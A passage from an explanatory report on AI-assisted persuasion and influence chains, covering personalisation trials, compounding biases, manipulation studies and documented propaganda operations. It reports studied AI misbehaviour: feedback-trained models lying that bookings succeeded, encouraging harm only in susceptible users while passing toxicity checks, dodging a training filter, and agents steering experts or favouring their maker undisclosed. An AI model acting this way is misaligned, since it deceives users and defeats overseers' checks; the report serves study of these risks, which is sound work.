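The other reading is that none of the models knew the participants well enough. The same nine facts can describe thousands of people. They might identify Walter as an older shopkeeper without showing that he supported the last transport project until it went over budget, or that he trusts his sister's opinion on city politics. Months of messages might show both. Argyle and colleagues note that some hard-to-obtain background information might matter, and that repeated contact might work differently from a single message. Hackenburg and Margetts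 also suggest treating their result as a lower bound on what models can do.

For profiles with little information and single political messages, the evidence favours the first reading. We can conclude much less about long histories, because none of these trials gave a model months of somebody's messages or followed the same people while a system learned what worked on them. The closest attempts used ten old Reddit posts and a few minutes of heart-rate data. The newest models in these comparisons also date from early 2025. Later models may turn a long history into one coherent argument, where ChatGPT merely piled up traits, but they may also write better generic arguments, so the gap between personalised and generic arguments needn't grow.

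A trial could test this by giving one group the best generic conversations, a second group conversations based on their own history, and a third group conversations based on a stranger's history. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether any benefit came from the fit to the person or just from more specific writing. All three groups would need the same model and similar numbers of factual claims, and the researchers would have to measure opinions again months later. To detect a one-point gain over the generic conversations, they would need about 7,100 people in the first two groups, even after adjusting for starting opinions. People in the second group would also have to hand over months of private messages.

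## Joining the parts: user feedback, hidden aims and small biases that add up

Most trials so far changed one thing at a time, such as the order of a feed or the wording of a message, and many of the effects were small. A chain can combine several small effects on the same person into a shift that no single stage would cause.

### Three small pushes

Suppose a resident initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the levy is worth its cost. The selecting system slightly favours findings that help the campaign, the narrating system words them slightly favourably, and the targeting system picks the version that suits this resident slightly better than the others. Each of these three biases multiplies the resident's odds by 1.3.

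| Stages that push | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| One | 1.30 | 56.5% |
| Two | 1.69 | 62.8% |
| Three | 2.20 | 68.7% |

An inspector who tests each system separately and allows a shift of up to seven points would approve all three, since none moves belief by more than 6.5 points. Together they move it by almost 19 points. To keep the total within seven points, the inspector would have to limit each system to about 2.3 points, and detecting a shift that small takes about nine times as many participants as detecting a seven-point shift. Testing the whole chain at once would be easier.

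The factor of 1.3 is invented, and multiplying the factors assumes that the effects are independent. The effects may overlap, because wording has less effect on a reader whom the findings have already convinced. In the trial against expert persuaders, extra claims added less and less. The effects may also reinforce each other, if good wording does more for strong findings than for weak ones. None of the trials described so far measured selecting, narrating and targeting separately and then together.

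A better objection is that unrelated systems would tilt in unrelated directions. If each of the three were equally likely to push for or against the levy, all three would agree only a quarter of the time. Otherwise two would cancel each other out, and belief would move 6.5 points. The difference between shared and random tilts grows with the length of the chain. Ten stages that all push the same way would take belief from 50% to 93%, whereas ten with random tilts would leave it between 37% and 63% about two times in three.

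So a great deal depends on whether the stages push in the same direction. The levy campaign's systems do because they have the same instruction. Stages could also do so because the same model runs all of them, or because they all learn from the same user reactions.

### Four coin flips and a recommendation

Random tilts cancel out over a large population, but one person can still happen to get tilts that mostly point the same way. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts worked with an AI agent whose opinions the researchers had set by flipping coins. The analysts practised causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what a policy changed. They had to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or discontinue it.

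In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), analysts had to make four choices, each with two defensible options: whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two comparison methods to use, whether to cover all members or only enrolled farms, and whether to weight farms equally or by production. A separate coin flip for each analyst and each choice determined which option the agent would favour. The agent was instructed to argue honestly and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

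In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report that the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. An option was 72 percentage points more common when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. A fifth coin flip set the agent's opinion on the recommendation itself. Its effect was smaller, at 17 points, and could be chance (p = 0.069). But the first four coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The earlier choices seem to have largely settled the recommendation before anybody discussed it.

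That last result comes from an exploratory analysis of 50 people, and the agent was a single system, not a chain. But it is the closest measured case of small biases adding up, because each choice shaped the analysis that the next one worked on. Because the coins served no common aim, they didn't push the group consistently in one direction, but they mattered a lot for each analyst.

Many of the analysts may have had no opinion to change. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent gave its view first in 77% of the decisions, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. The study is also limited because it used one task with synthetic data, the analysts knew the methods but not farming, and the researchers registered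 their plan after the first 17 people had started.

The analysts also had good reason to follow the agent, because with it they produced better work in less time. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median analyst took 90 minutes without AI and 65 with the agent. Since both options in each decision were defensible, a reviewer looking for mistakes would not have found the bias.

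Asking the analysts would not have revealed it either. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that six analysts guessed the study was about AI influence, but none suspected that someone had assigned the agent its opinions.

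Outside the laboratory, nobody randomly assigns an agent's opinions for each user. KIberblick reports that an agent without assigned opinions picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If a thousand analysts used it, most would get results biased in the same direction, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. Herdagdelen and colleagues warn about this kind of false consensus.

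A shared bias can also favour the company that made the model. The research group Truthful AI asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, after mentioning that the user might invest in an AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly didn't disclose the influence. The group found similar undisclosed biases in other companies' leading models. An operator who runs all three stages on one model may therefore get the same bias at each stage without intending to. Neither study tested whether a model's preferences stay the same when it ranks articles, writes text and picks recipients, so how often this happens is unknown.

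### Learning from reactions

User feedback can also give a shared bias to stages that started with unrelated ones. The chain sends its messages, records who clicks, replies or signs, and uses that record to adjust what it selects, how it writes and whom it contacts in the next round. X's ranking formula already uses past reactions to predict new ones, and a chain can do the same at every stage.

Suppose 2% of the narrating system's drafts exaggerate what the levy would achieve, and each of these draws 1.5 times as many reactions as an accurate draft. In each new round, the system writes the two kinds in proportion to the total reactions each kind drew in the last one. The odds that a draft exaggerates start at 2 to 98 and grow by a factor of 1.5 per round, so 13% of drafts exaggerate after five rounds and 54% after ten. Nobody asked the system to exaggerate, and a check of the first batch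 would have found 98% of the drafts accurate.

One stage's choices can also distort what the other stages learn. Say the targeting system happens to send the text about late shifts mostly to the bus users' group, whose members click on anything about buses. The narrating system attributes the clicks to its text and writes more about late shifts. The selecting system attributes them to findings F1 and F2 and stops passing on F3 and F5. Soon the targeting system has only bus stories to send, and bus users are the best audience for those. Each system has learned correctly from its own records, but the campaign ends up writing to people who would have voted yes anyway.

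In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a single small open model, Llama 3 8B, on user feedback. In each round, the model talked to users, all played by other language models. The researchers collected a thumbs up or thumbs down for especially good or bad conversations, then retrained the model on these ratings.

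In one setting, the model was a booking assistant whose tool returned an error. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users confided that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated the model highly if it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds, despite its initial safety training.

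The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background details in the conversation, such as signs that they relied heavily on the chatbot. It encouraged only them and still gave everyone else sensible advice. This is personalisation rather than targeting, and it made the harm very hard to find. A reviewer who read the conversations of 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of missing every susceptible user. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) found no difference between this model and the original.

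Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in safety training data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores. Using a second model to remove problematic conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying about bookings. However, the assistant learned instead to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, which avoided both the error and the filter.

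The susceptible users rewarded harmful advice because Williams and colleagues had designed them to. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn through training to find such people if they exist, but not how many there are. Two pieces of evidence from real people also suggest that rewarding user approval can encourage harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Wen and others in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about facts and code. *The AI You Like Most Is the One Taking Over Your Decisions* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. By Illingworth's account, users approved most of the conversations that distorted what they believed, valued or did. This correlation suggests that a company that trained on such approval would reward these distortions,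 but it doesn't show that any company has done so.

### Competing for an audience

Reactions also determine who wins when several operators want the same audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how such competition affects a model's honesty. They had two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, compared two drafts at a time and explained their preferences. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning drafts and, in one version of the method, also to predict what the audience would think.

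The trained models beat their untrained versions in most comparisons, though not by much. The largest gain was for Qwen's social media posts, which won 57.5% of the time. The table shows how often GPT-4o found problems in the texts before and after the training version that used the audience's thoughts.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
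| Campaign statement uses populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Campaign statement contains disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Post encourages harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Post contains disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, reflects a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Llama's rate on the same task fell by more than a quarter, so this kind of training does not always make a model less honest.

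El and Zou tested one result on real people, who compared pairs of product descriptions by Llama and preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This confirms that training a model to please a simulated audience can also make its writing more appealing to people, but it doesn't show that people were rewarding deception. Misrepresentation in Llama's pitches rose by only 0.3 percentage points, far too little to explain a result six points above an even split. Most of the gain must have come from other changes in the writing, and the extra falsehoods may have been a side effect, like the errors in the *Levers* experiments.

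El and Zou argue that competition would still make the problem hard to stop, because a company or campaign gains from a more persuasive model while the public suffers most of the harm from its falsehoods. If the levy's supporters refused to train on reactions and its opponents didn't, the supporters would lose some support with each round of training they skipped. The size of that loss depends on real voters, and the simulations provide little evidence about them.

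### Assistants with a hidden aim

In those experiments nobody told the models to deceive. An operator can also give a model an aim that is hidden from the user. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 233 people. Before and after talking to an assistant, they rated four options in hypothetical situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a friend. One option was best and three were harmful, for example a product that didn't exist or blaming oneself for the fight.

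One assistant tried to help. A second had secret instructions to promote a harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of established psychological tactics.

| Outcome | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional decisions | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to a harmful option, financial decisions | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
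| Called the assistant helpful, emotional decisions | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Called the assistant helpful, financial decisions | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |

The 2025 paper gives inconsistent figures for the helpful assistant in financial decisions, 28.3% in the results and 35.8% in the abstract, but the gap is large either way. The final version, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026, reports a shift towards inferior options of up to 38 points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026).

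The list of tactics did not lead more people to switch. This fits the experts' study, where an agent that used no tricks changed most decisions by arguing for one side. The tactics may have made the influence easier to notice. In the financial decisions, 29% of participants in that group mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim. With about 40 people in each group, that difference could be chance.

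Participants' choices in Sabour and colleagues' trial had no real consequences for them. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book that they would receive. A random fifth of the catalogue was secretly sponsored. With a search engine that gave sponsored books better placement, 22.4% of people chose one, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. With a chatbot that promoted them, 61.2% did, and the vast majority did not notice any steering. The stakes were low, though, and most people have little reason to resist a recommendation when every option is free.

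### Where a sponsor can enter

A chatbot that praises a sponsored book is only the most visible case. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, set out a framework for influence at any point in a system. They define commercial influence as the change that an intervention makes to the probability of an outcome:

Influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

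Here x is the promoted product, u is the user's preferences, c is the context, such as the question asked, and P is the probability that the system recommends x or the user selects it. The term do(π) means somebody has intervened in the system in a particular way, and do(∅) means nobody has. The definition resembles uplift, except that the intervention can change the system's behaviour as well as the user's.

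Qiu and Mei distinguish four levels at which a sponsor can intervene. At the first, the system names a product, and this is the only level that produces a sentence somebody could label as an advertisement. At the second, it frames the answer so that a whole category looks attractive. For example, someone who asks about tiredness reads mainly about vitamin deficiency, which benefits companies that sell supplements. At the third, it steers the user's next step, for example by suggesting a particular website. At the fourth, it shapes what the user likes over months of conversations.

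The sponsor need not touch the final text at all. Suppose Walter asks an AI agent to find a loan that will carry his shop through the roadworks. The agent opens one of two comparison sites, reads the offers and recommends a lender. For a lender called L, the probability is a sum over the two sites:

P(L) = Σ P(agent opens the site) × P(L appears there) × P(agent recommends L if it appears)

Suppose the agent normally opens site A half the time and site B the other half. L appears in the results 80% of the time on site A and 10% on site B, and the agent recommends it half the times it appears. Then P(L) = (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) × 0.5 = 22.5%. The table shows what L could gain by influencing each step.

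| What changes | P(L) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.5% | |
| Agent opens site A 90% of the time | 36.5% | 14.0 |
| L appears 10 points more often on both sites | 27.5% | 5.0 |
| Agent recommends L 60% of the time if it appears | 27.0% | 4.5 |
| All three | 49.8% | 27.3 |

The largest single gain comes from the first step, which Walter never sees. Once the agent has opened site A, lenders that appear only on site B have no chance, however well they suit him. Qiu and Mei call this a cascade. The combined gain of 27.3 points is larger than the sum of the three separate gains, 23.5 points, because a better chance at one step increases the effect of an improvement at the next.

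The main advertising systems that companies had documented by May 2026 were more restrained, and generally kept labelled advertisements apart from the model's answer. Much of the evidence for the other three levels comes from demonstrations of what is possible. In one that Qiu and Mei cite, website owners made their pages up to about 40% more visible in AI answers by adding quotations, citations and statistics. They didn't need the AI company's cooperation, so a company that refuses all advertising can still pass on commercial influence.

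The definition of influence is clear but hard to apply, because it requires knowing what the system would have done without the intervention. The system's answers vary from run to run, so finding this out takes many comparisons, and outsiders usually can't switch the intervention off to make them. The baseline also may not be neutral. An agent that picks the same five options in 91% of runs is strongly biased even without a sponsor, but the formula would count that bias as zero influence.

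### Whom Walter can complain to

Different companies may own the comparison site, the agent and the model behind it. If Walter ends up with an expensive loan, each could have been partly responsible. Measuring each part's effect doesn't settle how to divide the blame. If a regulator adds each intervention separately to an untouched system, the three effects add up to 23.5 points. If it instead removes each one from the full combination, P(L) falls by 16.8, 6.0 and 8.3 points, which adds up to 31.1. The actual combined effect was 27.3 points, so the first method leaves 3.8 points unassigned and the second assigns 3.8 too many.

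The right remedy also depends on who intervened and why. Qiu and Mei match paid advertising with disclosure rules, a platform's preference for its own products with competition law, and interference by unauthorised outsiders with better security. All three kinds of intervention can produce the same recommendation, so Walter can't tell from the answer which authority to approach.

The levy campaign raises the same difficulty without any sponsor. It could buy its selecting system from one firm and its narrating system from another, and place the texts as advertisements on Meta's platforms. If Walter then learned about the roadworks, the first firm could correctly say that every finding it passed on was true, the second that it included everything it received, and Meta that it didn't write the text. The campaign gave the instruction, so it would bear the most responsibility, but it might not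 know that Walter's message lacked finding A4.

If one company ran every stage, it could compare the ten original findings with the message Walter received. When different firms own the stages, each may hold only its own inputs and outputs, and may have good reasons not to share them, such as Walter's privacy. Each firm can also improve its results on its own measure, such as clicks per message, without learning how the whole chain affects people. Someone with a harmful aim can likewise combine models that each passed its developer's safety tests, without any developer seeing the combination.

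## Chains already in use in propaganda, advertising and research

Most of the covert campaigns that researchers and AI companies have exposed are less automated than the levy campaign. Language models do much of the writing, while people set the aims and usually arrange how the text reaches an audience. Advertising companies have the most complete chains, which they run legally and sell as a product.

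### CounterCloud and other early tests

In 2023, a developer using the name Nea Paw built a demonstration called CounterCloud. The program collected articles from Russian state outlets such as RT and Sputnik and selected which ones to answer. A language model wrote rebuttals, and the program published them under the names of invented journalists, with comments from invented readers. According to *Wired*, the system took about two months to build and cost about $400 a month to run.

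CounterCloud automated selecting and narrating information, but it had no audience because its developer, Nea Paw, never released it on the open internet. Paw's estimate that its text was convincing 90% of the time is therefore one person's opinion.

Real campaigns also found it harder to reach an audience than to produce text. In 2024, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, banned several covert operations. Its investigator Ben Nimmo said that AI gave them more text and better translations but did not solve the problem of distribution, KQED reported. All of those operations mixed AI text with human text.

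The same year, researchers at a NATO-accredited centre in Riga simulated the targeting stage in *AI in Precision Persuasion* (Haiduchyk, Shevtsov and Bergmanis-Korāts, 2024). They used posts about farmers' protests in Europe to divide social media users into groups, and had language models write messages for each group. They concluded that even limited data allowed "powerful messages tailored to a narrow audience". The simulation doesn't show that the messages would have changed anybody's mind.

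Haiduchyk and colleagues also found traces of AI in real TikTok and Facebook advertisements that promoted political parties and encouraged the protests. They could not tell how common such advertisements were, because the available detectors missed so much AI-generated content. One of the three best tools they found classified all 40 test texts as human-written, although language models had produced half of them.

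### How CopyCop rewrote the news

The most detailed evidence from a real campaign concerns CopyCop, a network of websites that look like news outlets. It distributes stories for Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation. The French agency VIGINUM, which monitors foreign interference online, and Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, exposed CopyCop's French sites in 2025. Some impersonated newspapers such as *Le Monde* and *Ouest-France*.

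*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) compares 2,646 French articles from 84 of the sites, covering the year to December 2025, with 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects from 12 French press sources.

Icard and colleagues learned much about the chain from its mistakes. On 50 of the 84 sites, at least one article contained traces of the model's instructions or other leftovers from the writing process. In 81 articles the model presented itself as a character it had been playing, such as an expert with over 30 years of experience, and in 42 it switched to English. Another 115 contained remarks about the task, for example that the original article did not mention President Emmanuel Macron. Together these make up 9% of the articles. The counts are estimates, since the researchers used a language model to find the traces and did not test it against human judgments.

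One article included the model's point-by-point report on how well it had followed a ten-point editorial specification. Some points required the model to extract an existing article, rewrite it in French so that it looked different, and leave out any mention of other media. Others required a political line hostile to Macron and Ukraine's leaders and favourable to Vladimir Putin.

The source article in this case was about the American sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, but the model added condemnations of Ukraine's president and military. Another point, on France's economic problems, was to be included only if the source mentioned them. The model wrote that the source didn't, but still included some economic criticism in its attack on Macron.

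Icard and colleagues compared the whole collection with the ordinary press, and several of the differences match the specification.

| Measure | CopyCop | French press |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation score | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Subjectivity score | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Objectivity score | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Articles that share over half their sentences with another article | Nearly 10% | 2.5% |

The quotation score is the share of sentences that contain a quotation. In an article of typical length, this works out to one or two such sentences on a CopyCop site and about six in the press. Readers of the CopyCop version therefore hear from fewer people, and would also struggle to find the original report without the names of other media.

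The articles were also more negative than press coverage. One blamed Macron's government for ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles and so worsening "an already critical economic situation". By one of the researchers' measures, the articles became more negative towards the end.

These comparisons can't show what using AI changed, because the two collections differ in purpose as well as authorship. Propaganda is often poorly sourced. Annotators found adequate sources in only 35% of a set of articles from an earlier campaign that VIGINUM identified in 2023, compared with 80% of mainstream articles. The leaked specification is better evidence because it links some of the differences to what the operators asked for.

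Which model the operators used is less certain. Insikt Group had named Meta's Llama 3 family, in versions that ran on the operators' own machines and would not refuse requests. Icard and colleagues tested this by having language models rewrite the articles, since models usually change a text less if AI wrote it. All three suspected Llama models changed the CopyCop articles less than the press articles. But so did two Mistral models that nobody had suspected, and one of these showed the largest difference. The test is therefore better evidence that AI wrote the articles than of which AI wrote them. If Insikt Group is right, the operators had no account that an AI company could close.

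Software clearly rewrote the articles at CopyCop, and probably nobody proofread at least those with obvious leftovers. Information was also selected, since each article began as somebody else's report and lost whatever the specification excluded. It is unclear from the articles whether a person or a program chose the reports. There is also no sign in them of individual targeting. A site showed every visitor the same article, and its language and borrowed newspaper name narrowed the audience only roughly. Icard and colleagues did not measure how many people read the articles or believed them.

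### A model that decided when to react

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a service that came closer to a full chain. A commercial operator promoted the political views of clients in several countries through more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook. Claude kept each account's personality consistent and wrote its comments in the right language. It also decided whether an account should like, share, answer or ignore someone else's post.

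Choosing which posts to answer combines selection with part of targeting, because a comment reaches the post's author and anyone who reads the replies. People still set the clients' political aims.

The fake accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, or hundreds per fake account. None of their content went viral, but Anthropic believes the operator wanted sustained contact rather than wide reach. Most of the views the operator promoted were moderate. The effect is therefore hard to judge from outside, because low reach wouldn't mean the campaign had failed, and the number of interactions doesn't measure whether people changed their minds.

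### What GoLaxy claimed it could do

In 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University analysed leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Their analysis, *The GoLaxy Documents*, describes a company that harvests data, builds precise profiles and spreads AI-written propaganda at scale. As described, these steps form a complete chain. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that the collection runs to 399 pages and that the two researchers believe GoLaxy can invent people tailored to a single target.

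The evidence for profiling is the most specific. According to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), GoLaxy's documents mention 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese platform WeChat and profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress. The documents don't show how detailed these profiles are or what GoLaxy does with them.

The evidence for automated delivery is much weaker. In an essay that The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reprinted, Goldstein and Benson wrote that GoLaxy had already deployed its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan. But The New York Times could not establish from the documents whether the company's main system, GoPro, had ever generated and distributed targeted propaganda automatically. Before Taiwan's 2024 election, GoLaxy recommended messages that it or others could use to exploit divisions among voters. Those recommendations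 helped with selection and targeting, but people may have carried out the remaining steps.

The documents' dates are another reason for caution. Most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The Hong Kong work concerned a security law passed in June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. GoLaxy identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts for that campaign, but persuasive AI characters were probably not talking to them at the time. GoLaxy later added the Chinese language model DeepSeek to its public platform.

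GoLaxy denies that it built a bot network or worked on elections. Its internal material promotes GoPro as a system that had already produced political effects, but the company had a commercial motive to exaggerate. The New York Times describes one campaign that seems to have achieved little. During the pandemic, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's policies, but public opposition still forced the government to abandon those policies. James Mulvenon, an expert on Chinese operations, told the newspaper that information operations are harder than they sound.

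Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, describes GoLaxy as part of a large Chinese industry that monitors and steers public opinion, mainly for domestic government offices. Many of its firms sell "smart" commenting systems in which people post the comments, while software assigns their tasks and talking points and tracks their work. Ohlberg finds that fully autonomous systems are still mostly in testing. Language models could matter more abroad than at home, because the industry has few staff who write foreign languages well.

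### Fake experts and fake journalists

An elaborate influence campaign may use AI for only a small part of its work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel with an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts and replies promoting the institute, not to write its articles. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name.

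Copying real scholarship is also a form of selection, and it gave the site credibility that generated text might not have. Typical posts still got few views, although some related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* followed in October 2026 and covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russian one ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre hired local people, who wrote much of what it published and apparently did not know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but also to produce some forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings.

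This is evidently a common use. The accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also had ChatGPT polish their work reports and asked it for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms.

The Russian operation had the widest reach of any that OpenAI has exposed, because of an incident that needed little AI. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Many Poles revile Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters in response.

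Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, its first at that level. The scale, from 1 to 6, rates how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts, so a high score doesn't mean the campaign changed many opinions. OpenAI also warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

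The Iranian operation relied on AI for more of its public writing. Its operators had ChatGPT refine long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and draft emails pitching them to editors. Small and medium-sized outlets published almost 100 of the articles under seven invented names between July 2025 and October 2026. A couple of human writers could manage that rate of six or seven a month, so the model probably contributed fluent English rather than volume. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago.

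The outlets' editors distributed the articles to their existing readers. Antoniuk reports that one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2. Across the 30 covert operations it has exposed, OpenAI finds that those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. But OpenAI sees only how people use its own models, so an operation could have automated other stages with other models.

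### The Reddit experiment

The best-documented chain that ran on real people was an academic one. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Someone who finds a reply persuasive can award it a symbol called a delta. The researchers' extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes almost every stage as automated:

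1. One model chose which posts to answer, dropping those that required knowledge of recent events.
2. For a random third of the posts, another model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
3. Language models drafted 16 replies, using these traits if they had them.
4. A further model compared the drafts in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a random delay, usually of about a quarter of an hour.

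AI wrote the replies, but a researcher reviewed each one for harmful content. The targeting was limited because the recipients selected themselves by posting.

| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Written in the forum's style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users' direct replies | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

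The comparison between personalised and generic replies is the fairest, because the researchers randomly assigned posts to receive one or the other. With about 160 posts in each group, the difference is about two deltas. This fits the larger trials, in which a short list of facts about a person added little or nothing.

The lead over human users is large but harder to interpret. Ordinary users include people who quickly write a single sentence, whereas each AI reply had been chosen over 15 others. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing their results with those of individual users, and the personalised replies still ranked above 98% of the forum's experienced persuaders. However, the researchers replied to 1,061 posts and counted only 478 because the rest were later deleted, and deletion may have depended on how the discussion went. A delta also shows only what someone was willing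 to say in public soon after the discussion.

Some of the persuasion depended on lies about who was writing. The forum's moderators, who made the experiment public in April 2025, found that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. It is impossible to tell from the results how much these invented experiences persuaded readers and how much the quality of the arguments did.

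The moderators also objected that nobody had agreed to take part or to have a model infer their ethnicity and politics, and that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI. The researchers replied that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible, that they had checked every comment, and that the public needed to know what malicious users could already do. The last point has some merit, because most trials of persuasion use paid participants who know that researchers are watching. But OpenAI had used a less intrusive design, testing its models on posts from the same forum by showing the replies to separate raters.

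According to the abstract, the university's ethics committee approved the study. The university later said that the committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and Reddit threatened legal action. The university at first defended publication as proportionate to the value of the findings. The researchers then decided not to publish, so the full study never went through journal review.

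### Advertisements that assemble themselves

Google and Meta offer businesses a lawful version of the whole chain. A company that uses Google's Performance Max supplies a goal, a budget and material such as pictures and a web address. Google's software can pick details from the company's website, turn them into headlines and descriptions, and combine these with the pictures. It then decides who sees which combination on Google Search, YouTube or Gmail, and adjusts later choices according to who buys. AI Max, a newer option for search advertising, can also rewrite an advertisement to suit what someone has just typed.

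Meta's Advantage+ can likewise generate variations of an advertisement's text and images and find an audience for it. In June 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta aimed to automate the entire process by the end of 2026, so that a business would provide only a picture of its product and a budget. The software might show the same car on a mountain road to one person and on a city street to another.

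People still choose the product and the goal, and they can reject texts they dislike. But they may never see the exact combination a given person received. If a hardware shop advertised this way, Walter could approve ten headlines and ten pictures without seeing all hundred pairings.

These systems can learn from each sale, but their published results aren't good evidence that they persuade people. Google has said that advertisers who turn on AI Max typically get 14% more conversions, such as purchases, at a similar cost per conversion. That figure doesn't show how many of the extra conversions the ads caused, since the software may be finding people who would have bought anyway.

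### Advertisements in assistants and news for one reader

AI assistants give advertisers a new kind of profile, built from what people say in conversation. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States, for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. Software matches an advertisement to the conversation and shows it, labelled, below the answer. OpenAI says that advertisers can't influence the answer or read the conversation. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram, though initially not in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

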